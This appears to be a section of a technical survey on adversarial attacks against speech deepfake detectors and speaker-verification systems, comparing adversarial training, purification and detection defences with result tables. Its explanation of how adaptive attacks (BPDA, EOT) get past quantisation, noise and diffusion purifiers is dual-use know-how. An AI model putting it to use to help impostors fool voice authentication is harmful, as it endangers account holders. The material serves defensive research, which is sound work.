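The organisers' later analysis lists the data augmentation used in 16 leading entries from ten teams, and the list does not include adversarial examples. The teams added noise and echoes, applied codecs and frequency filters, changed speed and pitch, and passed real speech through the waveform generators of speech synthesisers. Six of the ten used RawBoost. The low error of the best open entries therefore came from ordinary augmentation, self-supervised models and combining several detectors. The rules kept the organisers' filtered recordings out of the training data, but they do not appear to have stopped entrants from generating adversarial examples from the supplied speech.

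Rohdin and colleagues' submission shows how much performance could drop from the development set to the evaluation set. In the closed condition, they trained a residual network with added noise and echoes. Its EER was 12.2% on the development set and 23.3% on the evaluation set. For the open condition, they averaged its scores with those of detectors built on two self-supervised models and trained without augmentation. The combined system's EER was 3.0% on the development set and 9.3% on the evaluation set.

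Ali and colleagues tested ordinary changes as a defence more directly. They took a tenth of the training recordings and made nine altered copies of each: five with different kinds of noise and one each with an echo, MP3 compression, resampling and a low-pass filter. The filter removed frequencies above 8,000 Hz, the highest a recording with 16,000 samples per second can contain, so it should have changed very little. The retrained AASIST had an EER of 25.3% over the whole evaluation set, compared with 29.1% for the organisers' version.

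MP3 compression, which was among the training changes, raised the EER only slightly, from 16.9% on uncompressed speech to 18.0%. Codecs at telephone bandwidth raised it to between 29% and 32%, even though some of the resampled training copies had the same narrow bandwidth. On A17, the telephone version of the Opus codec raised the EER from 3.6% to 21.9%, more than the Malafide filter did. The comparison is not exact because compression also alters the live speech, but it shows that a non-adversarial change can be as harmful as an adversarial one.

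### Searching for the most harmful ordinary changes

*DeePen* (2025) also retrained deepfake detectors on ordinary audio changes. Detection improved greatly on the change used in training, but improved little or got worse on the others. This resembles the earlier finding that adversarial training protects best against perturbations of the kind and size used in training. A developer therefore has to choose which changes to include, and random augmentation is an inefficient way to choose. Suppose a detector's loss is 0.2 on recordings with added noise, 0.3 on MP3 recordings and 1.9 on recordings with an echo. Choosing among the three at random gives an average loss of 0.8 and uses two thirds of the updates on changes the detector already handles well.

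The alternative is to look for the worst change before each update:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\Big[\max_{T \in \mathcal{T}} L\big(f_\theta(T(X)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

$\mathcal{T}$ is a set of permitted changes, such as echoes, filters and codecs at various strengths. This is the adversarial training objective with $T(X)$ in place of $X+\delta$. The inner step searches for the worst change in $\mathcal{T}$ instead of the worst $\delta$. The developer limits the attacker by choosing what belongs in $\mathcal{T}$ rather than by setting $\varepsilon$.

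The search usually has to work differently from PGD, because many codecs provide no useful gradient and small steps cannot switch between an echo and a codec. A program can instead try a change, read the detector's score and try another, as a score-based attacker does. Ten possible changes allow 720 ordered chains of three different changes, even before their strengths vary, so trying every chain for every recording would be far too slow.

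Two systems from 2026, Proteus and ROGUE, automate this kind of search by looking for the chains of changes, or the weights on them, that degrade a detector's performance the most. The evidence for Proteus comes from a report by its vendor, which had an interest in the result. Kawa, Plata and Syga similarly use loss-based weights to choose among FGSM, PGD and FAB. A search over ordinary changes might need the same safeguards to stop one or two options from dominating the training.

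RawBoost and Malacopula both filter several powers of the waveform, but RawBoost draws the settings at random, whereas Malacopula optimises them to mislead a verifier. Training on random settings exposes a detector to typical distortions of this kind, but may never include the rare ones that an optimiser would find. A developer could train against those by alternating between attack and defence, as GANBA does, with an optimised filter in place of the generator. Live speech would need similar distortions in training, or the detector could learn to treat any filtered recording as a spoof and reject customers who call from an echoing room.

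Watermarks could create a similar false cue. An audio watermark is a faint signal that a publisher or speech generator adds so that software can later identify a recording's source. It perturbs the recording, although it is not designed to mislead a spoofing detector. If only the synthetic speech in the training data carries a watermark, the detector may learn to recognise the watermark and miss fakes without one. It may also reject live speech that a publisher has marked. Adding the same watermarks to live and spoofed training recordings would remove that cue.

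## What robustness costs in equal error rate

Adversarial training usually makes a model a little worse on ordinary speech. To judge whether the added robustness justifies this, an operator needs the same model's error rates on ordinary speech and under attack. Studies often report the error rate under attack as an equal error rate (EER), which can mislead because it assumes a threshold chosen after the attack.

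### A threshold that moves and one that stays

Suppose a verifier's scores average 0.7 for targets and 0.1 for impostors, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The operator sets the threshold at 0.4, three standard deviations from either average, and the clean EER is 0.13%. An attack then adds 0.4 to every impostor score. The two error rates are now equal at a threshold of 0.6, where both are 15.9%, but at the old threshold the verifier accepts 84% of the attacks. If the operator moved the threshold to 0.6, the verifier would reject 15.9% of targets even when there was no attack.

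Now suppose adversarial training produces a hardened model whose scores average 0.6 for targets and 0.15 for impostors, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The same attacker can raise impostor scores by only 0.1. The operator sets the model's threshold at 0.375.

| Measure | Original model | Hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean EER | 0.13% | 3.0% |
| EER under attack | 15.9% | 7.2% |
| Attacks accepted at the fixed threshold | 84% | 15% |

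Adversarial training roughly halves the EER under attack. At the fixed threshold, it stops more than four fifths of the attacks that succeeded against the original model. The recomputed EER therefore understates both the original model's vulnerability and the benefit of adversarial training.

Which model is better overall depends on how common attacks are. Let $a$ be the share of impostor attempts that are attacks, and add the false rejection rate to the false acceptance rate with equal weight. In percent, the totals are

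$$\text{original: } 0.13 + 0.13(1-a) + 84a, \qquad \text{hardened: } 3.0 + 3.0(1-a) + 15a.$$

They are equal when $a$ is about 0.08, so the hardened model is better once attacks make up more than about 8% of impostor attempts. This break-even rate rises to about 10% with the shares and costs of the 2021 ASVspoof challenge, which weight false rejections about 1.6 times as heavily as false acceptances.

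The recomputed EER also depends on whose recordings the attacker alters. If the attack on the original model also lowers every target score by 0.4, targets average 0.3 and impostors 0.5, and the EER rises from 15.9% to 84%. Yet at the old threshold the verifier accepts as many impostors as it did when only impostor recordings were altered. *Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders* (2021) describes an attack on both target and impostor recordings that raised a verifier's EER from 2.88% to over 70%.

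An impostor gains nothing from getting real customers rejected. *Adversarial Attacks on GMM i-vector based Speaker Verification Systems* (2019) adds that simple random noise can also make a verifier reject its owner's voice, so extra false rejections are weak evidence of adversarial weakness. The paper therefore focuses more on the rise in false acceptances. In their 2021 work on self-supervised defences, Wu and colleagues reported an EER only for unaltered speech. For speech under attack, they reported false acceptances and false rejections separately at a given threshold, which few studies of adversarial training do.

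A verifier can have a fairly low EER under attack and still be useless. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, a five-step attack raised the EER to 7.55% for SimAM-ResNet and 12.90% for ECAPA-TDNN. Their minimum detection costs were 0.963 and 0.996, where 1 is no better than accepting or rejecting everyone. This metric usually penalises false acceptances heavily, so a verifier can keep its cost low only at strict thresholds, where the attack had made both models perform badly.

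### Both error rates for the same detector

Two studies report a spoofing detector's clean EER and EER under attack before and after adversarial training, with no other addition that could explain most of the change. Kawa and colleagues trained against multiple attacks. More recently, Alavi (2026), in *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters*, started from a detector that combines AASIST with a large self-supervised speech model and trained it against filters like those in ASVspoof 5.

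Training optimizes eight filters of 257 taps each to fool the current detector, four by making spoofs look live and four by making live speech look spoofed. As in Malafide, the central tap stays at 1, but here the sum of the squares of the other taps has a fixed limit. Every filter is applied to both live and spoofed speech, so the detector cannot infer the label from the filter. The backward pass that updates the detector also updates the filters, so an epoch takes 6.9 minutes, compared with 6.7 for random filters. A further loss term, used with both kinds of filter, keeps a recording's embedding close to that of its filtered copy.

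Alavi trained detectors on the ASVspoof 2019 logical-access data, then attacked each one with a newly optimised Malafide filter applied only to the spoofs. The table gives EERs in percent, averaged over five training runs. In-the-Wild is a collection of real and fake speech found online.

| Training | 2019 data, clean | 2019 data, attacked | In-the-Wild, clean | In-the-Wild, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
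| Standard | 0.5 | 14.0 | 11.0 | 37.2 |
| Random filters | 1.6 | 8.7 | 13.2 | 36.7 |
| Worst-case filters, two smaller budgets | 1.5 | 5.1 | 13.1 | 27.8 |
| Worst-case filters, largest budget | 2.6 | 6.9 | 14.8 | – |
| One-step additive noise | 1.4 | 6.4 | 11.5 | 44.9 |

The fourth row is the only comparison with standard training that Alavi fixed in advance. The EER under attack halved, but the clean EER rose about fivefold. The two detectors had nearly the same average EER, 6.8% and 6.9%, across the attack, telephone speech, unfamiliar codecs and In-the-Wild. The third row looks better partly because Alavi picked its budgets after seeing test results. Five new runs gave an EER of 7.4% under attack on the 2019 data, compared with 5.1% in the table.

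A second preregistered study compared training with worst-case filters to training with random filters at equal budgets. Over ten runs, the In-the-Wild EER under attack was 28.7% with worst-case filters and 36.7% with random ones, and worst-case filters gave the lower EER in nine of the ten. In five new runs, the clean In-the-Wild EER was 2.1 points higher with worst-case filters than with random ones. The attack had not fully converged. Tripling its length raised the EER by three to four points for both kinds of training, and the gap between them remained.

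Alavi's attacked EERs are recomputed ones, but a rough conversion is possible. Assume, as in the invented example, that scores are normal with equal spread and that the attack shifts only the spoofs. Write each EER as $\Phi(-z)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. Then the false acceptance rate at the old threshold is

$$\Phi(z_{\text{clean}} - 2z_{\text{attacked}}).$$

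For the invented verifier, $z$ is 3 before the attack and 1 after it, which gives $\Phi(1)$, or 84%. For the preregistered comparison, the formula gives about 66% with standard training and 15% with worst-case filters, and the break-even rate is again about 8%. On In-the-Wild, with the smaller budgets, it gives 72% with standard training and 48% with worst-case filters, and the break-even rate is about 16%. Real detector scores may be far from normally distributed, so these figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. They suggest that worst-case filters are worth using where a substantial minority of spoofs are adversarial, but not where almost none are.

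### The studies side by side

The next table shows results before and after adversarial training. For accuracy higher is better, and for EER lower is better.

| Study | Measure (%) | Clean | Under attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jati and colleagues, PGD-10 training | Speaker accuracy | 94 → 92 | 0 → 43 | PGD-100 |
| Pal and colleagues, hybrid training | Speaker accuracy | 99.6 → 97.7 | 0 → 78.8 | PGD-40 |
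| Wang, Guo and colleagues, FGSM training | Verifier EER | 18.9% lower | 30.1% lower | FGSM |
| Wu and colleagues, SENet | Detector accuracy | 99.97 → 99.75 | 48.3 → 92.4 | PGD-10 |
| Kawa and colleagues, LCNN | Detector EER | 2.3 → 8.8 | 78.7 → 12.5 | FGSM, PGD and FAB |
| Zhang and colleagues, F-SAT | Mean of live and fake accuracy | 96.2 → 97.0 | 11.2 → 66.6 | Five steps, 0–8 kHz |
| Gomez-Alanis and colleagues, GANBA | Joint EER | 19.9 → not reported | 50.1 → 18.5 | GANBA |
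| Wang and Hansen | Detector EER | no matched baseline → 0.87 | not tested | – |
| Cui and colleagues, full system | Detector EER | 1.19 → 0.53 | 11.4 → 3.8 | PGD |
| Alavi, largest budget | Detector EER | 0.5 → 2.6 | 14.0 → 6.9 | Malafide |

Most comparisons within a column are invalid. Guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.4% among 251 speakers and an EER of 50% for a detector, so an accuracy of 43% is far better than chance, but an EER of 43% is only slightly better. Gomez-Alanis and colleagues' joint EER also includes the verifier's errors.

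The test data differ as well. Wu and colleagues tested on spoofs from the same generators as their training data. Accuracy started at 99.97%, so the test was too easy to show much of a loss, but errors still rose from 0.03% to 0.25% of recordings.

The table also does not show that Alavi's detector, at 6.9% under attack, is more robust than Kawa and colleagues' at 12.5%, because Kawa's group altered both live and fake speech, whereas Alavi filtered only the fakes. When Alavi also passed live speech through the attack filters, the EER after random-filter training was 25.5%, compared with 36.7% when only the fakes were filtered.

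A larger budget does not guarantee a stronger attack. When Kawa and colleagues doubled the FGSM budget from 0.0005 to 0.001, the undefended LCNN's EER fell from 81.3% to 70.7%.

Comparing the clean figures within a row is safer, except where adversarial training wasn't the only change. Cui and colleagues' full system also includes a new compression module, and Wang and Hansen's detector has several other additions. Results also vary by chance between training runs. For Alavi's standard detector, the EER under attack had a standard deviation of 4.1 points between runs, though the clean EER varied by only 0.1. Pal and colleagues give one figure per model, so a robustness gain of three or four points there could be due to chance. It is much harder to explain the result in Kawa's study by chance, because the clean EER almost quadrupled.

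### Do robust detectors lose useful high-frequency cues?

One explanation for the loss of accuracy on clean audio is that adversarial training teaches detectors to ignore the fragile high-frequency artefacts they rely on. Cui and colleagues agree that detectors rely on these artefacts, but they blame the loss on perturbing the whole spectrum, which they call a "blunt instrument".

Perturbing only the high frequencies in training reduces clean accuracy less than perturbing everything, so the loss seems to come mainly from perturbing low frequencies rather than from losing high-frequency cues. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on unaltered fakes fell steadily as the band of training perturbations reached lower. Cui and colleagues' clean EER rose only when they perturbed the frequencies below 4 kHz.

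Training with high-frequency perturbations also lowered the EER on fakes from familiar generators. On SpeechFake's main English and Chinese sets, whose generators appear in training, Cui and colleagues found that it fell from 1.94% to 1.35% for English and from 1.68% to 1.20% for Chinese, slightly larger relative drops than on the unfamiliar commercial services. This weakens a possible defence of the explanation, that both earlier tests used unfamiliar fakes, on which a detector loses nothing by ignoring high-frequency cues peculiar to the training generators.

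Researchers disagree about which cues detectors use. *SONAR* (2025) argues that modern detectors overfit to low-frequency patterns and ignore the high-frequency artefacts of neural synthesis. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite when they removed low frequencies from the test recordings. Both could be right, since Zhang's group tested RawNet3, while *SONAR* is concerned with detectors built on self-supervised or other large pretrained encoders, including Whisper. Repeating the removal test on one detector before and after adversarial training would show which cues it had stopped using.

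Speaker models also lose accuracy, even though a voice is not a faint artefact. The equal error rate of Pal and colleagues' network on clean speech rose from 0.45% to 2.32%, about the same fivefold rise as in Alavi's detector. Either speaker networks also depend on fragile details, or part of the increase has a more general cause.

Alavi's random filters raised the clean In-the-Wild EER by 2.2 points and left the EER under attack almost unchanged. Training on altered recordings or with an extra loss term can evidently make a detector less accurate on ordinary speech without making it more robust. Some of the accuracy loss that studies attribute to robustness may come from these changes to training instead.

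### Can adversarial training improve clean results?

The rival account is that adversarial examples act as a regulariser, which can improve a network's results on new recordings. The table's results for Wang and Guo's verifier, F-SAT, Cui's system, and Wang and Hansen's detector seem to support this.

Two of these results are weak evidence, because Wang and Hansen have no matched baseline and F-SAT's gain over the same detector with ordinary augmentation was less than one point. The verifier's gain may be due to the small size of TIMIT. Cui and colleagues provide the strongest evidence, because high-frequency perturbations alone lowered the clean EER from 1.19% to 0.91%. They did not attack that version, though, so it may not be robust. Their compression module reached the same 0.91% without adversarial training, and random noise inside the module accounted for half of its gain. This fits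 the regularisation explanation well, but it suggests that the effect is not specific to adversarial examples. The gain was also smaller with the larger Whisper model.

Jati and colleagues likewise suggest that less overfitting explains why their Lipschitz penalty raised clean accuracy from 94% to 96%. But they trained the network with the penalty for far longer than the ordinary one, which could also explain the gain. The ordinary network reached 98% in a separate test in the same paper, so two-point differences in either direction are hard to interpret. When Pal and colleagues trained the same design to 99.6%, all four kinds of adversarial training they tried lowered accuracy on clean speech by 1.9 to 3.4 points. Regularisation seems to help most where the baseline had room to improve.

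Batch normalisation layers that compute their statistics over clean and adversarial speech together could also explain some of the accuracy lost on clean speech. To avoid this mixing, Wang and Hansen used separate layers for each, a method from image recognition. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) reports that adding another set of layers for ordinary distortions improved results further. Without a matched comparison in speech, nobody can say how much the method contributed. Jati and colleagues' network would be a good test, because it has batch normalisation after every convolutional layer and was trained on evenly mixed batches.

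### When to stop training

The size of the trade-off also depends on which checkpoint (a saved state of the network during training) the developer keeps. Alavi normally kept the one with the lowest error on clean and compressed recordings from the 2019 development set. In a later experiment, Alavi chose the checkpoint by averaging that error with two EERs, one on unaltered recordings and one under a short filter attack. Both EERs were measured with spoofs from four unfamiliar generators in the ASVspoof 5 development data. Alavi then tested the chosen checkpoint on other speakers and four other generators.

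| Training | Checkpoint chosen on | Clean EER | EER under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Familiar generators | 10.5% | 47.4% |
| Standard | Familiar and unfamiliar generators | 5.1% | 18.3% |
| Worst-case filters | Familiar generators | 13.0% | 31.7% |
| Worst-case filters | Familiar and unfamiliar generators | 10.5% | 19.5% |

With the new rule for choosing a checkpoint, the standard detector was about as robust as the adversarially trained one and had half its clean EER. The chosen checkpoint came after one epoch, compared with six or seven on average under the old rule. Clean EER and EER under attack both fell, so in this case there was no trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Across all 48 runs of the experiment, however, clean EER on familiar generators rose by 0.5 points and EER under attack by 0.9.

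This is the strongest reason to doubt that robustness brings a fixed increase in equal error rate. A network that trains for too long on a few generators may rely on details that are specific to those generators and easy to filter out. Stopping early would then help against both new generators and attackers. The evidence is still thin, with three runs per setting and only one corpus, used both to choose and to test the checkpoints. The new selection rule also directly favours robust checkpoints because it includes an attack.

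The way Kawa and colleagues chose checkpoints may have raised their EER on unaltered (clean) recordings. They combined the accuracies on clean recordings and on each attack into one score, in which clean recordings counted for no more than any single attack. A checkpoint could therefore be chosen because it improved on several attacks, even if it got worse on clean recordings. An operator who expects few attacks would give clean accuracy more weight, and might find a less robust checkpoint from the same training run with a clean EER well below 8.8%.

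## Purification, detection and tests by an attacker who knows the defence

The two main alternatives to retraining are purification, which cleans every recording before it reaches the model, and detection, which rejects recordings that seem altered. Either can reduce the error rate under attack to a few percent, which adversarial training rarely does. But most of these results come from tests in which the attacker ignored the defence, and the error rises sharply when the attacker takes it into account.

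### Purification with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a generative network trained to remove noise. To purify a recording, a program adds noise to it and then uses the network to remove the noise step by step. For an input $x_0$, the noisy version at level $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ rises. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.8$, a perturbation of 0.01 shrinks to 0.009 and is buried under noise with a standard deviation of 0.45. The network then rebuilds a plausible signal from what is left.

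Synthesis artefacts, like adversarial perturbations, are faint, so strong purification can remove the evidence a spoofing detector needs. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) therefore varies the purification strength with the input.

1. Purify the recording's magnitude spectrogram lightly and rebuild the waveform with the original phase.
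2. Score the original and the purified copy with the detector, and subtract the second score from the first. A successful attack depends on exact values, so its score should drop, while an unaltered recording's score should barely move.
3. Compare the drop with a threshold, $\mu + \gamma\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the drop on unaltered recordings.
4. If the drop is below the threshold, keep the original score. If it is above, purify the original recording much more strongly and score the result.

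They trained the purifier on live and spoofed speech, so that it would not make spoofs more like live speech. The test used 600 live recordings and 600 spoofs from the ASVspoof 2019 logical-access data. The attacker altered only the spoofs, with full access to the detector but no knowledge of the purifier. The table gives EERs in percent. Quantisation rounds every waveform sample to a coarse grid.

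| Detector | Defence | Unaltered | PGD, largest change | PGD, total change | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | None | 1.17 | 61.92 | 49.42 | 46.50 |
| AASIST | Quantisation | 4.08 | 4.08 | 5.42 | 7.00 |
| AASIST | Diffusion, fixed strength | 4.11 | 9.17 | 10.42 | 5.75 |
| AASIST | Diffusion, varying strength | 1.83 | 4.25 | 5.00 | 2.08 |
| RawGAT-ST | None | 1.25 | 21.04 | 26.47 | 20.70 |
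| RawGAT-ST | Diffusion, varying strength | 1.67 | 4.33 | 4.58 | 1.61 |
| Res-TSSDNet | None | 2.17 | 57.49 | 50.08 | 38.47 |
| Res-TSSDNet | Quantisation | 8.33 | 17.43 | 12.71 | 54.29 |
| Res-TSSDNet | Diffusion, varying strength | 2.83 | 19.37 | 15.68 | 21.40 |

RawGAT-ST looks fairly robust without a defence only because the EER uses a new threshold. At the original threshold, 73% of PGD attacks of the first kind succeeded.

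Much of the gain comes from not strongly purifying live speech. On development data under the first attack, AASIST had an EER of 24.4% when every recording was strongly purified and 9.3% when only flagged recordings were. The attacker had altered only spoofs, so nearly all the flagged recordings were spoofs, and any damage from purification that made them score less like live speech helped the detector.

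The method is slow for a login. On one workstation GPU, it took an average of 8 to 15 seconds to process an unaltered recording and 31 to 52 seconds to process an attacked one.

### How much of the work is done by noise

*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* separately tests the parts of AudioPure, a diffusion purifier that works on the waveform. A 50-step attack raised an ECAPA-TDNN verifier's EER from 1.25% to 69.35%, and AudioPure lowered it to 3.85%. Adding the noise without removing it lowered the EER to 4.05%, while scaling the recording without adding noise left it at 69.35%. Against this attack, using the diffusion network to remove the noise lowered the EER by only 0.2 percentage points and took most of the computing time.

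They therefore dropped the denoiser and trained a smaller component, PnP, to choose the noise. It combines a pattern $\tilde\varepsilon(x)$, predicted from the recording, with ordinary Gaussian noise:

$$\varepsilon(x) = 0.7\,\frac{\tilde\varepsilon(x)}{\lVert\tilde\varepsilon(x)\rVert_2} + \sqrt{1-0.7^2}\;\epsilon.$$

The main version, PnP-Diff, mixes this into the recording using one step of the diffusion formula, with a weight of 0.01. The verifier stays fixed during training. For both the original and the attacked recording, the loss penalises the noisy version if the cosine similarity between its embedding and the original's is below 0.9. This resembles adversarial training of a front end, except that the researchers generated the training attacks once, against the unprotected verifier, and did not regenerate them as PnP improved.

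PnP-Diff had an EER of 1.75% on unaltered speech and 4.45% under the 50-step attack. Plain Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 gave EERs of 2.95% and 3.80%, respectively. Learning the noise preserved accuracy on unaltered speech better but gave no more protection against this attack. Although PnP-Diff was trained only on attacks against ECAPA-TDNN, it also protected three other verifiers, whose EERs under attack were between 0.70% and 2.90%.

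The self-supervised defence that Wu and colleagues built in 2021 passes a recording's features through networks trained to reconstruct speech from corrupted input, which should treat the adversarial perturbation as corruption. The same networks also detect adversarial recordings with about 80% accuracy.

Neither of the 2026 papers compares its defence with an adversarially trained model. Joshi and colleagues made that comparison for speaker identification in 2021, and got the best protection from random noise combined with a vocoder, a program or network that generates a waveform from a spectrogram. Chen and colleagues argue in their 2022 study of defences that the attacks in that comparison did not properly account for the randomness of the noise, which made the defence look more robust than it was.

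*A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found on LibriSpeech that a purifier can restore the verifier's decision without restoring the recording. The study measured how close the cleaned waveform came to the original. Purifiers built without knowledge of the attack weakened its effect on the verifier, but did not eliminate the perturbation and degraded the speech. Training purifiers on pairs of original and attacked recordings hardly helped against iterated gradient attacks, which compute a fresh perturbation for each recording. Purifiers trained this way removed much more of the perturbation when a single trained network had generated all the attacks.

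That difference supports the earlier suspicion that GANBA's generator leaves a recognisable trace. The perturbation almost disappeared only when the researchers trained the generator and the remover together. Joint training suits a privacy tool, where one party disguises a voice and another restores it, but an impostor has no reason to cooperate with the defender.

### Detection by comparing two scores

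If resynthesizing the audio disrupts an adversarial perturbation, the verifier's score changes, and that change can reveal the attack. *Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders* uses this idea.

1. Score the test recording against the enrolled voice, giving $s$.
2. Convert the recording to a spectrogram, generate a new waveform from it with a vocoder, and score that, giving $s'$.
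3. Reject the recording if $|s-s'|$ exceeds a threshold.

The operator sets the threshold using only unaltered speech, for instance so that 1% of it is rejected, and so needs no adversarial examples to build the detector. In an invented example where the detector rejects any recording whose score changes by more than 0.10, a customer's recording passes because its score moves from 0.71 to 0.68, while an attacker's is rejected because its score falls from 0.66 to 0.24.

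The PnP paper also tested the same rule with several purifiers in place of the vocoder, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The rule detected 96.60% of attacked recordings with PnP-Diff, 95.95% with SpeechTokenizer (a neural codec that compresses and regenerates speech) and 94.55% with plain Gaussian noise. The choice among these purifiers matters far less than how common attacks are. Among 10,000 logins with ten attacks, a detector with these rates would catch nine or ten attackers and turn away about 100 honest callers.

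The attacker in that experiment did not know about the comparison. An attacker who did would look for a perturbation that fools the verifier while keeping $s'$ close to $s$. Kayhan and Yan tried such an attack on a similar detector, which sets a threshold on the score drop. The share of attacked recordings it flagged fell from 93% to 33% for AASIST and from 94% to 34% for RawGAT-ST.

### Attacking through the defence

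An adaptive attack optimises the perturbation $\delta$ against the purifier and the model together. If $g$ is the purifier and $f$ the model, the attacker raises the loss of $f(g(X+\delta))$ instead of $f(X+\delta)$. This can be harder than attacking the model alone because some defences cause gradient masking, which Pal and colleagues checked for in their trained networks.

Quantisation is the simplest case. In 16-bit audio, samples are whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767, and Chen and colleagues rounded them to multiples of 512. Samples of 1,000 and 1,001 both become 1,024, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack can't use it to work out how to change the sample. But small changes can still affect the output. A sample of 1,270 also rounds to 1,024, while adding 11 gives 1,281, which rounds to 1,536. With $\varepsilon = 0.002$, or about 65 units, an attacker can push roughly a quarter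 of the samples across a rounding boundary if their values are spread evenly, which changes each of those samples by 512 after rounding.

To find such changes, the attacker computes the loss with the real defence but, when working backwards, replaces its gradient with that of a smooth approximation. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), and the usual approximation is to pretend that the defence changes nothing. Random defences need a different remedy, because a gradient computed for one draw of the noise may be useless for the next. The attacker averages over $R$ draws:

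$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} \nabla_X L\big(f(g_{r_i}(X)),\,y\big).$$

This technique is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Averaging over $R$ draws divides the random error by $\sqrt{R}$, so 100 draws reduce it to a tenth of its single-draw value.

Both 2026 papers include an adaptive attack on the purifier. The table gives EERs, in percent, under this attack and under an ordinary attack with the same type of perturbation limit.

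| Model | Defence | Attacker ignores the defence | Attacker targets the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | Gaussian noise, 0.01 | 3.80 | 41.60 |
| ECAPA-TDNN | AudioPure | 3.85 | 10.40 |
| ECAPA-TDNN | PnP-Diff, one step | 4.45 | 11.15 |
| ECAPA-TDNN | PnP-Diff, two steps | 4.10 | 9.35 |
| ECAPA-TDNN | PnP noise added at full weight | 6.70 | 53.30 |
| AASIST | Quantisation | 4.08 | 16.67 |
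| AASIST | Diffusion, fixed strength | 9.17 | 26.67 |
| AASIST | Diffusion, varying strength | 4.25 | 25.00 |
| RawGAT-ST | Quantisation | 9.16 | 20.00 |
| RawGAT-ST | Diffusion, fixed strength | 9.25 | 14.17 |
| RawGAT-ST | Diffusion, varying strength | 4.33 | 13.33 |

Plain noise appeared to work as well as any other defence against the ordinary attack, but it failed almost completely against an attacker who knew about it. PnP-Diff contains less Gaussian noise than the plain version, yet its EER stayed near 11%. Its learned pattern may protect the verifier, or it may only make the gradient harder to follow. The paper doesn't describe averaging over noise draws, though the attack's momentum does some averaging across steps. An easy further test would be to try the attacks built against plain noise on PnP-Diff.

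For AASIST, the adaptive attack removed the advantage of varying the diffusion strength, and simple quantisation did better. On RawGAT-ST, the new method led fixed-strength diffusion by 0.83 points, equivalent to one recording in a test with 120 live and 120 spoofed recordings. The adaptive attack also used only 20 steps, with eight draws per step, whereas the ordinary PGD attack on RawGAT-ST had needed 100 steps. Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that a longer attack might do more damage.

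### Twenty-two transformations against informed attackers

The broadest of these tests is still the one by Chen and colleagues, who released their code as the SpeakerGuard platform. They tried 22 ways of transforming the input: four in the time domain, three frequency filters or resamplers, seven speech-codec settings and eight versions of a new method that compresses features. They ran seven attacks against these transformations, four white-box and three black-box.

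The first model was an older statistical system that assigned each recording to one of ten enrolled speakers. The table shows its percentage accuracy against an attacker who ignored the transformation, with $\varepsilon = 0.002$.

| Transformation | Unaltered | PGD-10 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random noise | 89.2 | 77.8 | 81.2 |
| Quantisation | 86.8 | 61.2 | 67.2 |
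| Median smoothing | 83.9 | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Opus codec | 88.6 | 17.4 | 23.3 |
| Feature compression | 94.0 | 16.3 | 20.8 |
| Mean smoothing | 98.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MP3, variable bit rate | 99.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Mean smoothing, which had protected one of Wu and colleagues' spoofing detectors, did not help here, even against an attacker who did not know about the defence. Against the transformations that did work, the longer attack did less damage than the shorter one. An attack that ignores the defence is optimised against the undefended model, so extra steps do not necessarily make it more effective against the defended one.

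Most of the protection disappeared when the attacker accounted for the transformation. Smoothing and filtering are differentiable, so the white-box attacks needed no special technique. BPDA worked against quantisation, and EOT worked against random noise and random feature compression. The randomness still hindered black-box attacks, because two queries with the same recording return different scores. Chen and colleagues suggest that a better black-box search might overcome this.

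The results for codecs depended on whether the bit rate was variable or constant. With variable-bit-rate AAC and MP3, BPDA lowered accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack by 70 and 60 points without adding much noise. It failed against constant-bit-rate codecs, where the adaptive PGD attack did no more damage than the ordinary one. The output of these codecs does not line up in time with the input, so treating them as if they left the signal unchanged gives a poor gradient. Carlini-Wagner attacks could still defeat constant-bit-rate AAC and MP3, but with signal-to-noise ratios about 20 and 18 dB lower. FakeBob, which estimates gradients from scores and needs no approximation of the codec, cut accuracy with constant-bit-rate AAC by 53 points when it queried the defended system. BPDA's failure therefore shows that these codecs resist one way of computing the gradient, which is much weaker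 evidence than resisting every perturbation within the budget.

### Adversarial training with feature compression

The researchers then combined transformations with PGD-10 training of the AudioNet network, which identifies 251 speakers. Their new transformation uses k-means clustering to group frames with similar features, then replaces each group with its average. At a ratio of 0.2, the best setting for the older system, 400 frames become 80. The clustering starts from randomly chosen frames, so the same recording gives a slightly different result each time.

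All the attacks in the next table targeted the full system and used 50 draws of the random transformations per step. Kenansville is the signal-processing attack that had defeated adversarial training alone. The numbers are accuracies in percent.

| Defence | Unaltered | PGD-10 | PGD-100 | Kenansville |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 training alone | 95.67 | 58.19 | 53.83 | 0.03 |
| With quantisation | 95.74 | 72.12 | 64.08 | 0.31 |
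| With random noise | 95.57 | 61.10 | 59.22 | 39.80 |
| With mean smoothing | 93.59 | 53.83 | 43.12 | 0.03 |
| With downsampling | 95.32 | 51.44 | 44.06 | 0.69 |
| With feature compression | 97.81 | 93.65 | 85.50 | 39.94 |

Adding a transformation can make adversarial training less effective, as smoothing and downsampling did. Feature compression improved every reported result. Chen and colleagues think its randomness helps as data augmentation does, by exposing the network to more varied examples.

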